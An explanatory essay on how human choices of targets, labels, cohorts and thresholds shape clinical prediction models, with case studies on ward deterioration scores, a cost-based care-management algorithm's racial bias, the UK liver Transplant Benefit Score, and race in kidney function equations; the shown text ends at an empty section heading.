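# Human judgment in how clinical AI problems are framed, how it fails, and how to test it

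## How a clinical aim becomes a prediction problem

A clinical prediction model is a program that estimates how likely a patient is to have an event such as a cardiac arrest or a return to hospital within a month. It bases the estimate on facts from the patient's record, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to check on, test or treat first. Developers usually build a model with machine learning, in which software fits patterns in the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They then test it on held-back records of other past patients.

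Before developers can build a model, people have to decide what event it should predict, which patients count, and how good its predictions must be before anyone acts on them. Together, these choices are the formulation, which turns a clinical aim into a problem on which developers can train and score a model. Most of the choices look technical, but many also determine whose illness counts and how many false alarms a nurse should put up with. The ordinary test of a model is poor at exposing mistakes in these choices because developers base the test on them.

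### From an aim to an alert

One clinical aim is to find ward patients who may deteriorate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate and links delays in stepping up their care to more deaths.

Deterioration is the construct of interest here, but no instrument measures it directly, and doctors have not agreed on what it is. According to *Defining clinical deterioration* (2013), early studies searched old charts for adverse events, later ones counted complications such as cardiac arrest, and those current in 2013 looked for abnormal vital signs, which leaves out things like frailty. In *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, Malycha, Andersen and colleagues (2022) planned to agree on a definition through a survey of about 60 people and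 a consensus meeting. They wanted to tie deterioration to the moment a patient first needs extra organ support. They also wanted a definition that software could extract from ordinary electronic records, so the data hospitals already keep limited even this attempt to start from the concept.

Developers therefore predict a target, a quantity they can define exactly. The target is usually a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for the construct. The common proxies for deterioration are unplanned transfer to an intensive care unit (ICU), cardiac arrest and death. Malycha and colleagues note that a transfer depends on available beds, the clinician's opinion, local rules and the patient's advance directive. They add that arrest and death are easy to record but come very late, and that arrests are too rare to be much use for building a model.

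Next, someone writes the rule that gives each patient a label, which is the recorded value of the target. They also have to choose the rule's categories. *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (2021) defined deterioration as unplanned ICU transfer, after discussions with critical care physicians. It counted only the first transfer in a stay and excluded patients who came from the operating room, since those transfers are routine, and patients who came straight from the emergency department.

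The team next chooses the inputs, the pieces of information the model receives. The ward score described in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* uses 97, including nursing documentation. Its developers stopped using a blood gas or lactate result after 24 hours, because clinicians tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse. Teams also differ in how they define the cohort, the patients who remain after exclusions. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* leaves out people in hospice or palliative care because their treatment plans differ, while the eCARTv5 study did not specifically exclude them.

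Finally, the team picks a metric for judging the model, a threshold above which the model raises an alert, and an action to follow the alert. At four of the seven hospital campuses that Edelson and colleagues studied, the alert went to the phones of rapid response nurses, who help deteriorating ward patients.

Three published versions of this problem are all easy to defend. One counts unplanned ICU transfers. Another, which both Edelson and colleagues and the eCARTv5 developers used, counts ward deaths and ICU transfers within 24 hours. The third, which the clinical pages team used, counts rapid response calls, unplanned transfers and cardiac arrests. The table below applies all three to eight invented patients and gives their risks from an invented model trained on ICU transfers. The last column shows whether each patient really got worse, which no hospital database contains.

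| Patient and next 24 hours | Model's risk | ICU transfer | Transfer or ward death | Call, transfer or arrest | Really got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blood pressure collapses, moves to ICU | 80% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: breathing fails, moves to ICU | 70% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C: nurse calls rapid response team, which finds nothing wrong | 60% | no | no | yes | no |
| D: stable, moves to ICU for observation because a bed is free | 40% | yes | yes | yes | no |
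| E: in palliative care, worsens and dies on the ward | 20% | no | yes | excluded | yes |
| F: stable | 15% | no | no | no | no |
| G: worsens, ICU is full, rapid response team treats on the ward | 10% | no | no | yes | yes |
| H: stable | 5% | no | no | no | no |

If the target is ICU transfer, the model learns from E and G as patients who were fine. Adding ward deaths makes E a case but still leaves G out. Adding rapid response calls includes G, but also C, who had nothing wrong. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, 52.3% of the 5,114 deterioration events were rapid response calls, 35.9% were ICU transfers and 11.8% were cardiac arrests. Some of the patients who had calls presumably went to the ICU later, but a target of ICU transfers alone would miss the rest.

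### What the usual scores measure

The most common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. With ICU transfer as the target, the table has three cases and five non-cases, or 15 pairs. The model ranks 14 of the 15 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.93. Its one error is scoring D, a case, below C, a non-case.

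Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are correct under the chosen label. If the hospital sends an alert at 40% or above, A, B, C and D trigger one and three of them have a recorded transfer, so the PPV is 75%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the labelled outcome occurs. The eight risks add up to 3.0 expected transfers, and there were three. (A proper check would also compare them within bands of risk, which needs more than eight patients.)

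The model no longer looks excellent when the same predictions are scored against the last column. The cases are now A, B, E and G, and the model ranks 11 of 16 pairs correctly, so the AUROC falls to 0.69. The PPV is 50%. The predicted risks of the four lowest-risk patients add up to 0.5 expected cases, but two of those patients got worse.

The model was the same in both calculations, and adding a million patients with the same kind of label to the test set would not have helped, because their labels would carry the same error. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) conclude more generally that when the training and test labels share an error, the test results cannot show developers where the model goes wrong. Developers have to find out from a source outside the test, such as someone who reads the charts.

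Even when the label is sound, the choice of performance measure can change how far apart the scores appear. Edelson and colleagues compared six ward scores on 362,926 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.895 for eCART, 0.829 for NEWS, a points system that staff can add up without a computer, and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of these scores. The relative differences in PPV were larger. At thresholds where each score caught about half of the readings that came before a deterioration, the PPV was 17.3% for eCART, 9.5% for NEWS and 6.3% for the Epic index. Deterioration is rare at any given moment, so even a small rate of false alarms among the many stable patients produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

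The eCARTv5 developers trained their model on the same outcome that the study used for this comparison, which could have favored it. This probably does not explain why eCART came first, because it also came first when the outcome was death alone. We cannot tell from an AUROC whether the combined outcome of ward death or ICU transfer was the right one to predict.

Social scientists have long studied this kind of question, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring their methods to computing. They treat a target as a measurement of a construct and examine its reliability (whether measuring the same thing again gives the same answer) and its validity (whether it measures the right thing). ICU transfer has poor reliability because patient D gets the opposite label on a night with no free bed. Validity requires several kinds of evidence, such as whether the measure covers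 the whole construct and whether it predicts related facts that were used in neither the target nor the model.

Checking one measure against another helps only if the second is sound. Jacobs and Wallach point to scores for the risk of reoffending that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Two such scores will tend to agree, but both will miss every crime that led to no arrest. Agreement between two ward scores trained on ICU transfers would likewise reassure a hospital without good reason. It is also unclear whether more or fewer transfers would be better. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, does not rank monitoring systems by ICU transfers, because a transfer may mean that the patient got worse or that staff stepped up care at the right time.

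Jacobs and Wallach also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about values, a distinction that is useful in hospitals. Better data would help answer how closely ICU transfers track organ failure, which is a measurement question. Whether a hospital should count an expected death in palliative care among the events it tries to catch is a question of values, because the answer depends on the hospital's purpose.

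### How likely, and how much it matters

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces this split to the decision analysts of the 1950s, who separated the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is. The paper's example is whether to give hormone treatment to a 14-year-old boy who is short, but not extremely so. His growth hormone peaks at 8 on a test where normal is above 10 in the United States and above 7 in many other countries. Experts can argue about the cutoff and about how many centimetres he would gain. But even if everyone accepted the same probabilities, the boy might think a possible 2 cm is worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor might weigh rare side effects against little or no gain, and the insurer might disagree with both.

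The alert threshold depends on both quantities. Let B be the benefit of catching a deterioration and C the burden of a needless bedside visit. At risk p, an alert is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is above C / (B + C). If one catch is worth 19 needless visits, the threshold should be 5%. An alert that is right 6.3% of the time, like the Epic index at the setting above, is worth sending only if one catch justifies about 15 needless visits. Hospitals seldom state such a number. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* starts from workload, with a range of 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, which implicitly sets how many needless visits one catch must justify.

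Developers cannot supply only the probabilities and leave the utilities to clinicians and patients, because building a model already involves value judgments. Yu and colleagues show this even for the simple equation that laboratories use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. People chose whose data to fit it on, what to optimise, how much error to accept, which inputs to use and which results should trigger a decision. Combining outcomes into one target also involves a value judgment. When a model's developers count a rapid response call and a cardiac arrest as one event each, they give the two equal weight, which few doctors would do.

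Researchers can measure utilities. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in poorer health for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of normal health and 1 − p of death. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.9, the person has given the poorer state a utility of 0.9. These interviews are slow, so health systems often use averages from population surveys, which may not match an individual patient's utilities. As Yu and colleagues note, no procedure makes the utilities of patient, doctor and insurer agree.

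### How developers choose in practice

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, consider Passi and Barocas's study of a car finance project the most detailed account of a team making these choices. One of the pair spent six months in the data science team of a large American internet company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff decided that a good lead was one the dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team used credit scores instead, and then, based on market analysis and word of mouth, whether the score was above 500. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Too many fell in the range from 476 to 525, which straddled the cutoff. The model's best accuracy was slightly better than a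 coin flip, and the company halted the project.

By then the team had redefined "quality" as "credit score above 500" without explicitly debating the ethics of the change. It would have mattered to applicants, because matching each person to the most likely dealer gives nearly everyone some chance, while a cutoff can remove people below 500 from the lists. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, since it would also have copied the dealers' past prejudices. The team based its choice on the data it had and the price of getting more.

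Guerdan and colleagues found similar habits in interviews with 15 data scientists, seven in healthcare and eight in education. They recruited the participants through their own professional networks, so the study is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are. The participants weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and how easily a definition would transfer to another site. They compromised on validity but were often strict about performance. One participant in education went ahead with a project only if its AUROC reached 0.7. Another, modelling complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict and replaced it with a kidney outcome whose definition was closely related to laboratory markers already among the inputs. That participant was demonstrating a method and said the problem would matter more in a clinic.

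This is close to what *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls problem-shopping, in which developers look through the patient data they have for something to predict instead of starting from a clinical task and asking what data it needs. The paper compares this to cooking from whatever is in the fridge. Hospitals collect the data largely for reporting, communication and billing. The paper doesn't measure how common problem-shopping is, but people in the field share the worry. *Physicians' and Machine Learning Researchers' Perspectives on Ethical Issues* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews that asked 21 physicians and machine learning researchers open questions about ethics. Eighteen brought up the stage at which teams choose the problem, and one physician remarked that the innovation may not be what patients most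 need at the moment.

Guerdan and colleagues are more forgiving. They argue that most teams cannot collect new data to order, and that improvising with old data can be done with care. Their best example is a participant who had to define animal diseases that had no mature coding scheme. A vet read the clinical notes and picked out animals that the current definition had put in the wrong group, and the participant then added or changed a rule (one used the white blood cell count). They repeated this 20 to 30 times, stopping when the definitions covered the main features of each disease. The participant accepted that 10% of the labels would be wrong. That was also a judgment, but the participant made it knowingly, after checking the labels against the vet's reading of the notes.

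Improvising does not always work. Another participant was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten that damages the gut. The model predicted test results with good accuracy. Then the participant noticed that the patients with test results had already looked sick to their doctors, whereas the finished model would run on every patient at the clinic. This mismatch had not shown up in the accuracy figure. The team could not find a way around it and dropped the project.

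## Choosing which outcome to predict

The coeliac team caught its mistake before any clinic used the model. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a different mistake in a tool that American health systems were already using to decide who should get extra care. The tool predicted how much each patient would cost, and the health systems used that to measure how much care the patient needed. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

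The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments to coordinate their treatment. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce. Ideally, places would go to the patients who would benefit most, but identifying them requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict need.

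The developer of this tool chose total medical spending in the coming year as the proxy for need. The inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, all from the previous year's insurance claims. The developer deliberately left out race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. Primary care doctors received some background on patients above the 55th percentile and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

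### Equal scores, unequal illness

Most tools sold on this scale are proprietary, so outside researchers can usually study only their outputs. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured and in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

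Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts depend on doctors having diagnosed the conditions, so blood tests and blood pressure readings are a useful check. They showed that Black patients with a given score also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points. Based on earlier studies, a gap of that size implies a 30% difference in death rates.

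To find out how many places this affected, the researchers simulated swapping a White patient just above the cutoff for a sicker Black patient just below it, repeating this until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what an improved model would do. The simulation used how sick patients turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance, and it only replaced White patients with Black ones, although some sick White patients must have been below the cutoff too.

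The developer's ordinary checks would have missed this. The scores were well calibrated for spending in both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Even a direct comparison of average spending would have looked reassuring, because Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they were also sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. The shortfall appears only among equally ill patients. With the number of conditions held constant, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year, or $1,144 less with the specific illnesses held constant.

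A model can predict spending accurately and still be wrong about need. In an invented example, patients J and K each have four chronic conditions. J sees specialists regularly and costs $2,500 per condition, or $10,000 a year. K has trouble getting time off work and transport to the clinic, sees fewer specialists, and costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year. Even if a model predicts both costs to the dollar, a programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost of $10,000 or more will give a nurse to J but not to K.

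K would need a fifth condition to reach J's score. Among patients with a predicted cost of $10,000, then, those like J have four conditions and those like K have five. Both groups still go on to cost exactly $10,000, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

Obermeyer and colleagues trace the real difference in spending to two causes. Poverty makes care harder to use, even for people with insurance, because they may live far away, lack transport or childcare, or have inflexible jobs. Race also affects how patients and doctors interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The pattern of spending fits this account, since Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

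### The same data with other labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, all in the same way and without race. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients whom each model put at or above the 97th percentile, in the third of the data that the researchers had held back from training.

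| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A team choosing among these models on performance alone could have defended any of them. The model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much of the avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs, and about four percentage points less of the total cost. The Black share of the group it selected was nearly twice as high. That share, 26.7%, is also a more realistic guide than the simulated 46.5% to what changing the label could achieve, because it comes from a model that had to make predictions.

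Doctors could enrol anyone above the 55th percentile of the score, but they corrected it only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is well within chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors were not free to fix everything, but a human check on the score did not make up for the choice of label.

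After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which the paper does not name. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The two groups then kept the inputs and the training process and changed only the label, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test probably favored the new label slightly, since it counted illness and the label was partly based on health. Still, the result shows how much a developer could change without new patient data or a special fairness technique.

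### When spending is the right label

Spending has advantages as an outcome to predict. Claims data record it well, insurers already have those data, and dollars measure a hip fracture and diabetes on the same scale. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, given that the programme was partly meant to reduce costs. The choice was also common. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged the accuracy of ten widely used tools, including the manufacturer's, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models.

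For some purposes, spending is the right outcome to predict. An insurer working out next year's budget needs to know what its members will cost, so spending is the construct itself rather than a proxy. K really will cost $2,000 less than J, and a budget that left out this difference would be wrong. The same number becomes a problem when someone uses it to decide which of the two gets a nurse.

Even a payer that only wants to save money should hesitate to predict total spending. The evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review suggests that care management does not lower costs overall. It mostly prevents the sudden crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. A payer would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs, which would also serve patients' needs better than total spending would. In the experiment, switching from total to avoidable costs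 raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

The paper by Obermeyer and colleagues has changed how researchers talk about such tools. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven disputed algorithms and treats the mismeasured target, or "label bias", as a fairness problem separate from whether race should be an input. Its example of label bias is still a model that predicts spending in place of need. Obermeyer and colleagues also released a synthetic version of their data, and others have since tested language models on the spending problem. What has changed in hospitals is much less clear. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer planned to put a better label into a future version, but most products are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily establish how many of the tools in use in 2026 still predict total spending.

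### A benefit that stops after five years

A target also needs an end date. Survival is much closer to what patients care about than spending is, but the British scheme for allocating donor livers predicts it only over the first five years.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the scheme in March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose the recipient by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims for the change: more years of life from the donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury, which make up about half of the supply. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

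The charity British Liver Trust explains to patients that there are three possible goals when deciding who comes first: need, utility and benefit. Choosing by need puts the sickest patients first, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low, although these patients may not live as long with the new liver. Choosing by utility favours those who will live longest after a transplant, but more of the sickest die waiting. The scheme used benefit, which favours those who gain the most extra life from the operation. This is a compromise between need and utility, and is the hardest of the three to measure.

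The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit Score comes from two statistical models, one that predicts survival on the waiting list and one that predicts survival after a transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built both from the national transplant registry and describe them in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The models use seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. For each new liver, a computer calculates the difference between the two predictions for everyone on the list, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the largest difference.

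A survival curve gives the chance that a patient is still alive at each point in the future. The area under the curve up to five years is the average time the patient would live within those five years. Write S₁(t) for the chance of being alive at time t with the transplant and S₀(t) for the chance without it. The benefit is then the area between the two curves:

benefit = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

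The British Liver Trust describes the score more simply, as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. But some scores exceed a thousand, which makes sense for days of life but not for a difference between two probabilities.

The table shows two invented patients, one aged 30 and one aged 65, with each one's average chance of being alive during each of the next five years. Adding up a patient's row gives the area under their survival curve, in years.

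| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Years lived out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patient, with transplant | 95% | 92% | 90% | 87% | 86% | 4.50 |
| Aged 30, without | 80% | 60% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 2.45 |
| Aged 65, without | 40% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0.70 |

The benefit is 4.50 − 2.45 = 2.05 years for the 30-year-old and 4.50 − 0.70 = 3.80 years for the 65-year-old, so the older patient gets the liver.

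Removing the cap reverses the order, even though every prediction for the first five years stays the same. Suppose 85% of transplanted patients are alive after five years, and those survivors live another 25 years if they started at 30 and another 8 if they started at 65. This adds 21.25 years to the younger patient's benefit and 6.8 to the older patient's. The 30-year-old might also have survived past five years without a transplant. If the chance of that is one in five and such a survivor lives five more years, we subtract one year. The lifetime benefit is then 22.3 years for the 30-year-old and 10.6 for the 65-year-old.

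Real patients' scores look much like the capped ones. In modelling based on patient records from the Edinburgh transplant unit, median predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same for people aged 25 to 49 (1,573 days) as for people aged 60 and over (1,599 days). Without a transplant, it was 861 days for the younger group and 263 days for the older group. The median score was 706 for the younger group and 1,317 for the older group.

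The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, reports that a patient group objected to the five-year cap through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group warned that the cap would understate what younger patients gain, and that young adults would have to compete directly with older ones. The essay also points out that the cap undermines the reason for using a benefit score. If nearly everyone can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years with a new liver, the prediction after transplant hardly affects the ranking, and the score mostly measures need, in the sense of who will die soonest without a transplant.

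It is still reasonable to argue for ranking the 65-year-old first, because that patient will probably be dead within a year, while the 30-year-old has a good chance of being alive when the next liver comes. This argument is based on need, and it works only if the younger patient can wait. The Edinburgh modelling gives some reason to doubt that. Older and younger patients there had the same median severity on UKELD, a blood-test score that British doctors use for liver disease, and on two similar scores from abroad. Waiting-list data can also mislead, because patients leave the list when they get a transplant and nobody sees how long they would have lived without one.

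A longer horizon also has drawbacks. Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go, and differences in life expectancy unrelated to the liver would start to affect them. Coots and colleagues describe this worry about an American model that ranks people for lung cancer screening by the years of life they would gain. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, for reasons that include income and where they live, so such a model may rank them lower even when screening would work just as well for them.

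### The cancer anomaly and the officials' reply

The scheme had another problem besides the cap. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then gave them liver cancer as well and changed nothing else. Adding the cancer lowered the patients' chance of getting a liver. The model predicted that, without a transplant, a patient would survive about twice as long with a small tumour as with no tumour, and about one and a half times as long with a large one.

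As a result, patients with cancer rarely received livers under the score during the scheme's first three years (excluding a suspension for COVID-19). They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to a different group of people. If the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways, their model would predict longer survival for anyone put through it. Each model could look reasonable on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both. A reader's comment beneath the essay adds the defence that Raj and colleagues made in reply to Attia's team, that patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and that the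 cancer can return after an early transplant. That may well explain the pattern in the data, but it does not justify telling a particular patient that a tumour has improved their prospects.

NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022, which Narayanan and colleagues say corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it also set one input, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Both revisions kept the five-year limit.

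The age problem reached the public in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out about the score by accident. A liver specialist told the paper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was wrong, saying that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 by other routes. These figures show that some patients under 45 could score high enough, but not whether younger patients were at a disadvantage. To judge that, we would need to know how many were waiting, how ill they were and how long they waited. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, in which younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

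The official monitoring cannot settle the question either. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, compares the years before and after the change. After the change, between 6% and 12% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before. Survival one year after the transplant had not changed significantly. The figures are reassuring about safety, though the pandemic and the move to national sharing make it hard to attribute any of them to the score. They also cover no longer a period than the score's predictions do, so a scheme could do well on all of them and still lose decades of life by passing over younger patients.

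### Replacing the score

By April 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant was reviewing the whole scheme. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations jointly asked it to give more weight to years gained beyond the cap. They quote the finding that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list would outscore younger patients in urgent need. They also object that the score counts only survival, a problem that changing the horizon would not fix. Some patients wait for years in a condition that the prediction of death barely reflects. One of them, aged 46 at transplant, had an itch so constant that sleeping and working were almost impossible.

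The review's draft proposed a larger change than a longer horizon. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's September 2025 response to the draft, the committee recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. Age would no longer be an unadjusted variable, patients could appeal, and there would be a score calculator. PSC Support, which represents people with a bile duct disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, welcomed most of this. It agreed with the committee that there is not yet a well-tested measure of quality of life for this purpose, so the new target will need its own proxies.

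In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the committee had finished and that the work would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the letter about the cancer anomaly, is one of the two people leading that work. Patients may have to wait a while for the new scheme. PSC Support complained that some agreed changes to the current one had still not been made after more than five years.

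## Race categories and expert grades

The order in which American kidney patients wait for a transplant depends on an equation that, until July 2022, could include their race. If a hospital had recorded a patient as Black, the usual equation raised the estimate of their kidney function by about 16%. Doctors then read the result as they would any other laboratory value. People's classifications also enter clinical models in other ways, for example when a radiologist's grade serves as the label or when someone picks the groups for a fairness audit.

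### One blood test, two kidney estimates

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter blood. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. A muscular person makes more creatinine than a frail one, so the same reading can reflect different GFRs in different people.

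Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the race term to a 1999 equation whose developers argued that Black people have more muscle on average. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the developers of the 2009 successor equation pooled ten studies of 9,254 people in which researchers had measured GFR with a marker substance. They included race as a candidate predictor in a regression, and it stayed in the model with a multiplier of 1.159.

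*Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives the formula in full. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, it reduces to:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the formula gives 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6795, or 18.5. If he is recorded as Black, the formula multiplies that by 1.159, which gives 21.5.

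The difference matters because transplant rules require patients who are not yet on dialysis to have an eGFR below 20 to earn priority for time spent waiting, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. The table shows results for the same man under the old equation and its 2021 replacement, which has no race term. The last column shows the creatinine level at which he would reach an eGFR of 20.

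| Equation | eGFR at a creatinine of 3.5 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, recorded as Black | 21.5 | 3.7 |
| 2009, anyone else | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| 2021, everyone | 19.8 | 3.5 |

Under the 2009 equation, the man recorded as Black had to get sicker before his waiting time began to count. Obayemi and colleagues cite a modelling estimate of 1.9 years for the typical delay. The 2021 equation gives a result between the two old ones, so Black men now reach the cutoff earlier than before and other men slightly later.

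Clinicians also use eGFR to diagnose kidney disease, usually with a cutoff of below 60. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that removing the multiplier from the 2009 equation would raise the share of Black adults classified as having the disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 981,000 more people. A developer who used that cutoff to label cases would train a model on different labels for these people depending on whether the equation included the multiplier, even though their blood test results were the same.

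### Giving back the waiting time

In 2021 a task force from the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race from the calculation of kidney function. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national transplant rules, required the new calculation from July 2022. In January 2023 it also required transplant centres to find, within a year, Black patients whose kidney function score would have fallen to 20 earlier without the multiplier, and to apply to backdate their waiting time.

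They had processed 14,494 corrections by January 2024. Khazanchi and colleagues counted 21,119 by June 2025, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study reported by HealthDay (2026). The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both groups' rates then declined gradually at the same pace. This was not a randomised trial, but the comparison group makes a general rise in transplants a less likely explanation for the increase.

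At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 patients flagged on the national list as possible candidates, and only 109 got waiting time back, 2.7 years on average and 21 years in one case. Another 104 had no qualifying blood test in the hospital's records. The rest had died, left the list or already had a transplant. To qualify, a patient needed an old result that was above 20 with the multiplier and at or below 20 without it, and such results are often held by an outside clinic or a commercial laboratory. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some health systems erased old results calculated with race.

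Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* covers a proposed class action over the delay, brought against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the body that Northwestern's staff sent their corrections to. The network wants to be dismissed from the case and argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function. Whether or not that is a valid legal defence, it describes a common gap in how problems are formulated. One body set the threshold and others chose the measurement, so nobody had to justify the two together.

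### The case for keeping race

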